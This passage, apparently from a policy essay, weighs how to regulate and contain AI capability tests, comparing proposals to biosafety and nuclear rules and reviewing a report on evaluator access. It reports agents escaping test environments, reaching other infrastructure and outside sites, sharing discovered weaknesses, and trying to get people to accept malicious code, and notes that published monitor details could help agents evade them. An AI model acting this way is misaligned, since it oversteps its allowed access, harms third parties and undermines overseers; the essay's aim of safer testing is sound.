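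All three are still proposals, and SAFE is the only one with backers from both parties. The Commerce Secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately under SAFE, but most of the bill's measures would start only after 18 months. Even if Congress passed it before the end of 2026, those measures would not apply until the middle of 2028.

### The analogy with laboratories and nuclear sites

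*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal from November, calls for treating AI like nuclear material and dangerous pathogens. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and several other agencies would agree on a scale of hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards for each level. They would check the scale against real incidents and publish it within six months. Federal examiners inside the leading companies would then verify the safeguards.

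The proposal contains no specific rules for test environments, although a hazard level could include some. Its central principle is "the more dangerous it is, the tighter the controls". The two systems that the proposal borrows from help show how well this principle would work for a test.

American biosafety guidance has four levels, from ordinary teaching laboratories to sealed ones where staff wear pressurised suits. The level depends on the work as well as the organism, because procedures that spray droplets into the air are riskier. Security levels for capability tests should likewise depend on the test conditions as well as the model. GPT-6.2 Astra beat AISI's hardest range with its internet access off, and there are no reports that it reached anyone outside. Weaker models did reach outsiders when they had internet access. A scale that rated only the model would put stricter controls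 on the Astra test than on those riskier tests of weaker models.

Testers must choose their containment before they know what the model can do, and biosafety also offers a way to handle this. A laboratory with an unidentified sample can handle it cautiously until it knows more. Testers could likewise assume that a new model is somewhat more capable than its predecessor, and relax the controls only after the first results. AISI did roughly the opposite when it kept relying on a judgement about open internet access from earlier models.

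A pathogen escapes through a leak or an error, so a laboratory can estimate the risk from how often filters fail and gloves tear. An AI agent in a hacking test, however, searches for weaknesses, and at OpenAI agents passed on what they found to other agents. A record of safe runs with last year's models is therefore weak evidence about this year's. Two models of similar ability can also behave very differently, as Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 did in simulations, so a scale based on ability would treat them alike despite that difference.

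Nuclear categories are a better fit for one aspect of the problem, how far harm could spread. The Energy Department classifies its nuclear facilities by whether serious harm, if nothing stopped it, could reach beyond the site, elsewhere on the site, or only nearby. Testers could classify agents the same way. When o1 took control of the containers on its test host in 2024, the effects were local. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents reached other parts of the company's infrastructure, and in the earlier attack on Hugging Face they went beyond the site. Testers could base the controls on the worst of these outcomes that would be possible if the agent ignored all its instructions.

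AI tests differ from nuclear sites in how danger can be measured and how far harm can spread. Inspectors can weigh nuclear material, but there is no agreed unit for the danger of a model. Harm from a nuclear accident usually falls off with distance, whereas a problem in an AI test can reach any computer on the internet through a single open connection. Network checks would therefore have to provide much of the protection that limits on material provide at a nuclear site.

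The federal examiners may be the most useful part of the proposal. An examiner with access to all of OpenAI's teams might have connected warnings that no single team seems to have connected. However, under the proposal, examiners would work only at companies that develop the most advanced models. An examiner at Anthropic would have seen the open connection at Irregular only if the job included visiting vendors, and nobody would have examined AISI.

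### Access for outside evaluators

Stricter rules could also make it harder for independent evaluators to get access to models for testing. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence and security think tank RUSI, describes how developers restrict access because they fear for their security, which leaves evaluators without the information they need. The report drew on 39 experts and had Google's support.

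They list seven kinds of risk: theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, manipulation of the model, bypassing of its safeguards, accidental exposure, compromised credentials, and access that lasts too long. They match these risks with six types of access and divide responsibility for controls between developers and evaluators. Their principles include giving evaluators only the access they need, for a limited time.

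All seven risks concern the developer's model and secrets. The report leaves out the risk that a model attacks third parties during a test, although it came out in May, after some of the intrusions in Irregular's tests had already happened. Irregular's Omer Nevo was among the experts thanked in the report. The omission shows that a group drawn largely from the industry can miss a risk to people outside it. It does not suggest bad faith, since Anthropic did not know about the incidents either. Hurel and colleagues themselves warn that commercial pressure can give well-meaning developers blind spots.

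Rules about access should rank tests on two separate scales, one for what the evaluator could leak and one for what the agent could reach. The paper organises the risks partly by depth of access, which makes sense for theft, because an evaluator with the weights can leak them. But depth is a poor guide to the risk of harm to outsiders. An evaluator who can only send prompts to an unguarded agent has the shallowest access, yet the test may be very dangerous to others if the agent has tools and an internet connection. By contrast, an evaluator who studies the weights on a disconnected computer has deep access but puts no outsiders at risk.

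Much of the cost of security is fixed, so it is hardest on small organisations. Keeping one person on watch at all hours takes 168 hours a week, or just over four people working 40 hours each. That is about 8 per cent of the staff of a 50-person company like Irregular, but most of the staff of a five-person nonprofit. If every evaluator had to provide round-the-clock monitoring, the field might shrink to government institutes, a few large vendors and the developers themselves, and the public would lose some of the people most willing to criticise a model.

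A standard can avoid much of this by applying the expensive controls only where an agent could do harm. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science expects new evaluators to begin with automated tests, many of which only put questions to a model and grade the answers, and so need little containment. According to AISI, the French institute in the network advises evaluators with few resources to first identify the decision their results will inform, and to begin with light testing. This saves money and means that fewer evaluators need to run the riskiest tests.

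Small evaluators could share a facility for tests that need strong isolation. A developer could host them, as OpenAI did for METR's investigators, but the developer would then control the machines and the records. A public facility would leave evaluators more independent, and the research centres that the Federation of American Scientists recommends already have the buildings and staff. But one misconfiguration in a shared facility could affect everyone's tests, as it did at Irregular.

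### Whether a government tester can set the rules

One objection to giving AISI or a similar institute this role is that AISI's own agents tried to get real people to accept malicious code, so developers could fairly question its security advice.

One reply is that few organisations with much experience of these tests have avoided incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Irregular all had them, so excluding everyone who made a mistake would leave the rules to people who have never run such a test. The AI Security Institute (AISI) also handled the aftermath fairly well. It promptly published an account and paused until it had made the changes it promised. It then wrote up those changes in the hope of helping others who do similar work.

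This reply is sound but incomplete, because AISI chose the conditions for its own return and then judged that it had met them. Its main support came from the National Cyber Security Centre, another part of the British government. A developer that did the same would be accused of marking its own work. The incident is therefore a strong argument for having somebody else check AISI's tests, but a weak one against letting AISI help write the rules, since it gained knowledge that rule-writers need.

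Government institutes have conflicts of interest too. AISI relies on the goodwill of the companies whose models it tests, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that its early access to models has been under threat. An institute that demands expensive controls may worry that companies will stop cooperating. A legal right to test models would remove that worry. In the United States, the pressure may come from the White House. PBS News carried an Associated Press report in November that staff at CAISI, nominally an independent division of the Commerce Department, had recently been asked to report informally to an office there. A president who wants a model released quickly or held back could then try to influence the people who write the standards.

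The best arrangement would probably have public technical agencies write the standard, because they have less to gain from a lax one than companies do. Developers and evaluators would contribute what they know about running tests. A body that neither writes the standard nor runs the tests would check compliance, including at government institutes. A legislature would have to make the basic duties binding, since a voluntary standard has the least effect on the organisations that most need it. The ten American practices are a reasonable first draft of the technical part.

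### How quickly to act and how much to publish

Voluntary guidance is much faster than law. The American agencies published their practices about three months after the attack on Hugging Face, whereas the main duties in the SAFE AI Act would begin 18 months after the bill passed. Models change a great deal in that time, as the rise in ExploitGym scores suggests, so a statute that required a particular kind of sandbox could be obsolete before it took effect.

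Some duties do not depend on how capable the models are. A tester should state the scope of a test, check the isolation before the test begins, monitor the test while it runs, be able to stop it, and report incidents and near-misses. Congress or Parliament could put these duties into law and let an agency update the technical details. NIST, NSA and CISA expect the details of their own practices to keep changing as new technical solutions appear, which is a good reason to keep such details out of a statute.

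The evidence for making reports public is strong. Anthropic searched its records and found its intrusions only after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI had told only a classified government programme, Anthropic might have kept running its tests with the connection open. But publication does not guarantee that others will act in time, since AISI had an incident a few days later.

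Full openness has risks as well. An exact account of an escape could help other attackers, and agents may read what testers publish, as OpenAI's agents did with the ExploitGym paper. A public standard that described exactly what a monitor looks for could help agents evade that monitor. The Canadian institute in the international network favours being open about an evaluation's purpose and methods but withholding sensitive material such as cyber datasets. After an incident, testers could publish what failed, who was affected and when they noticed, but share the details of exploits and monitors only with the software's makers and other testers who need them.
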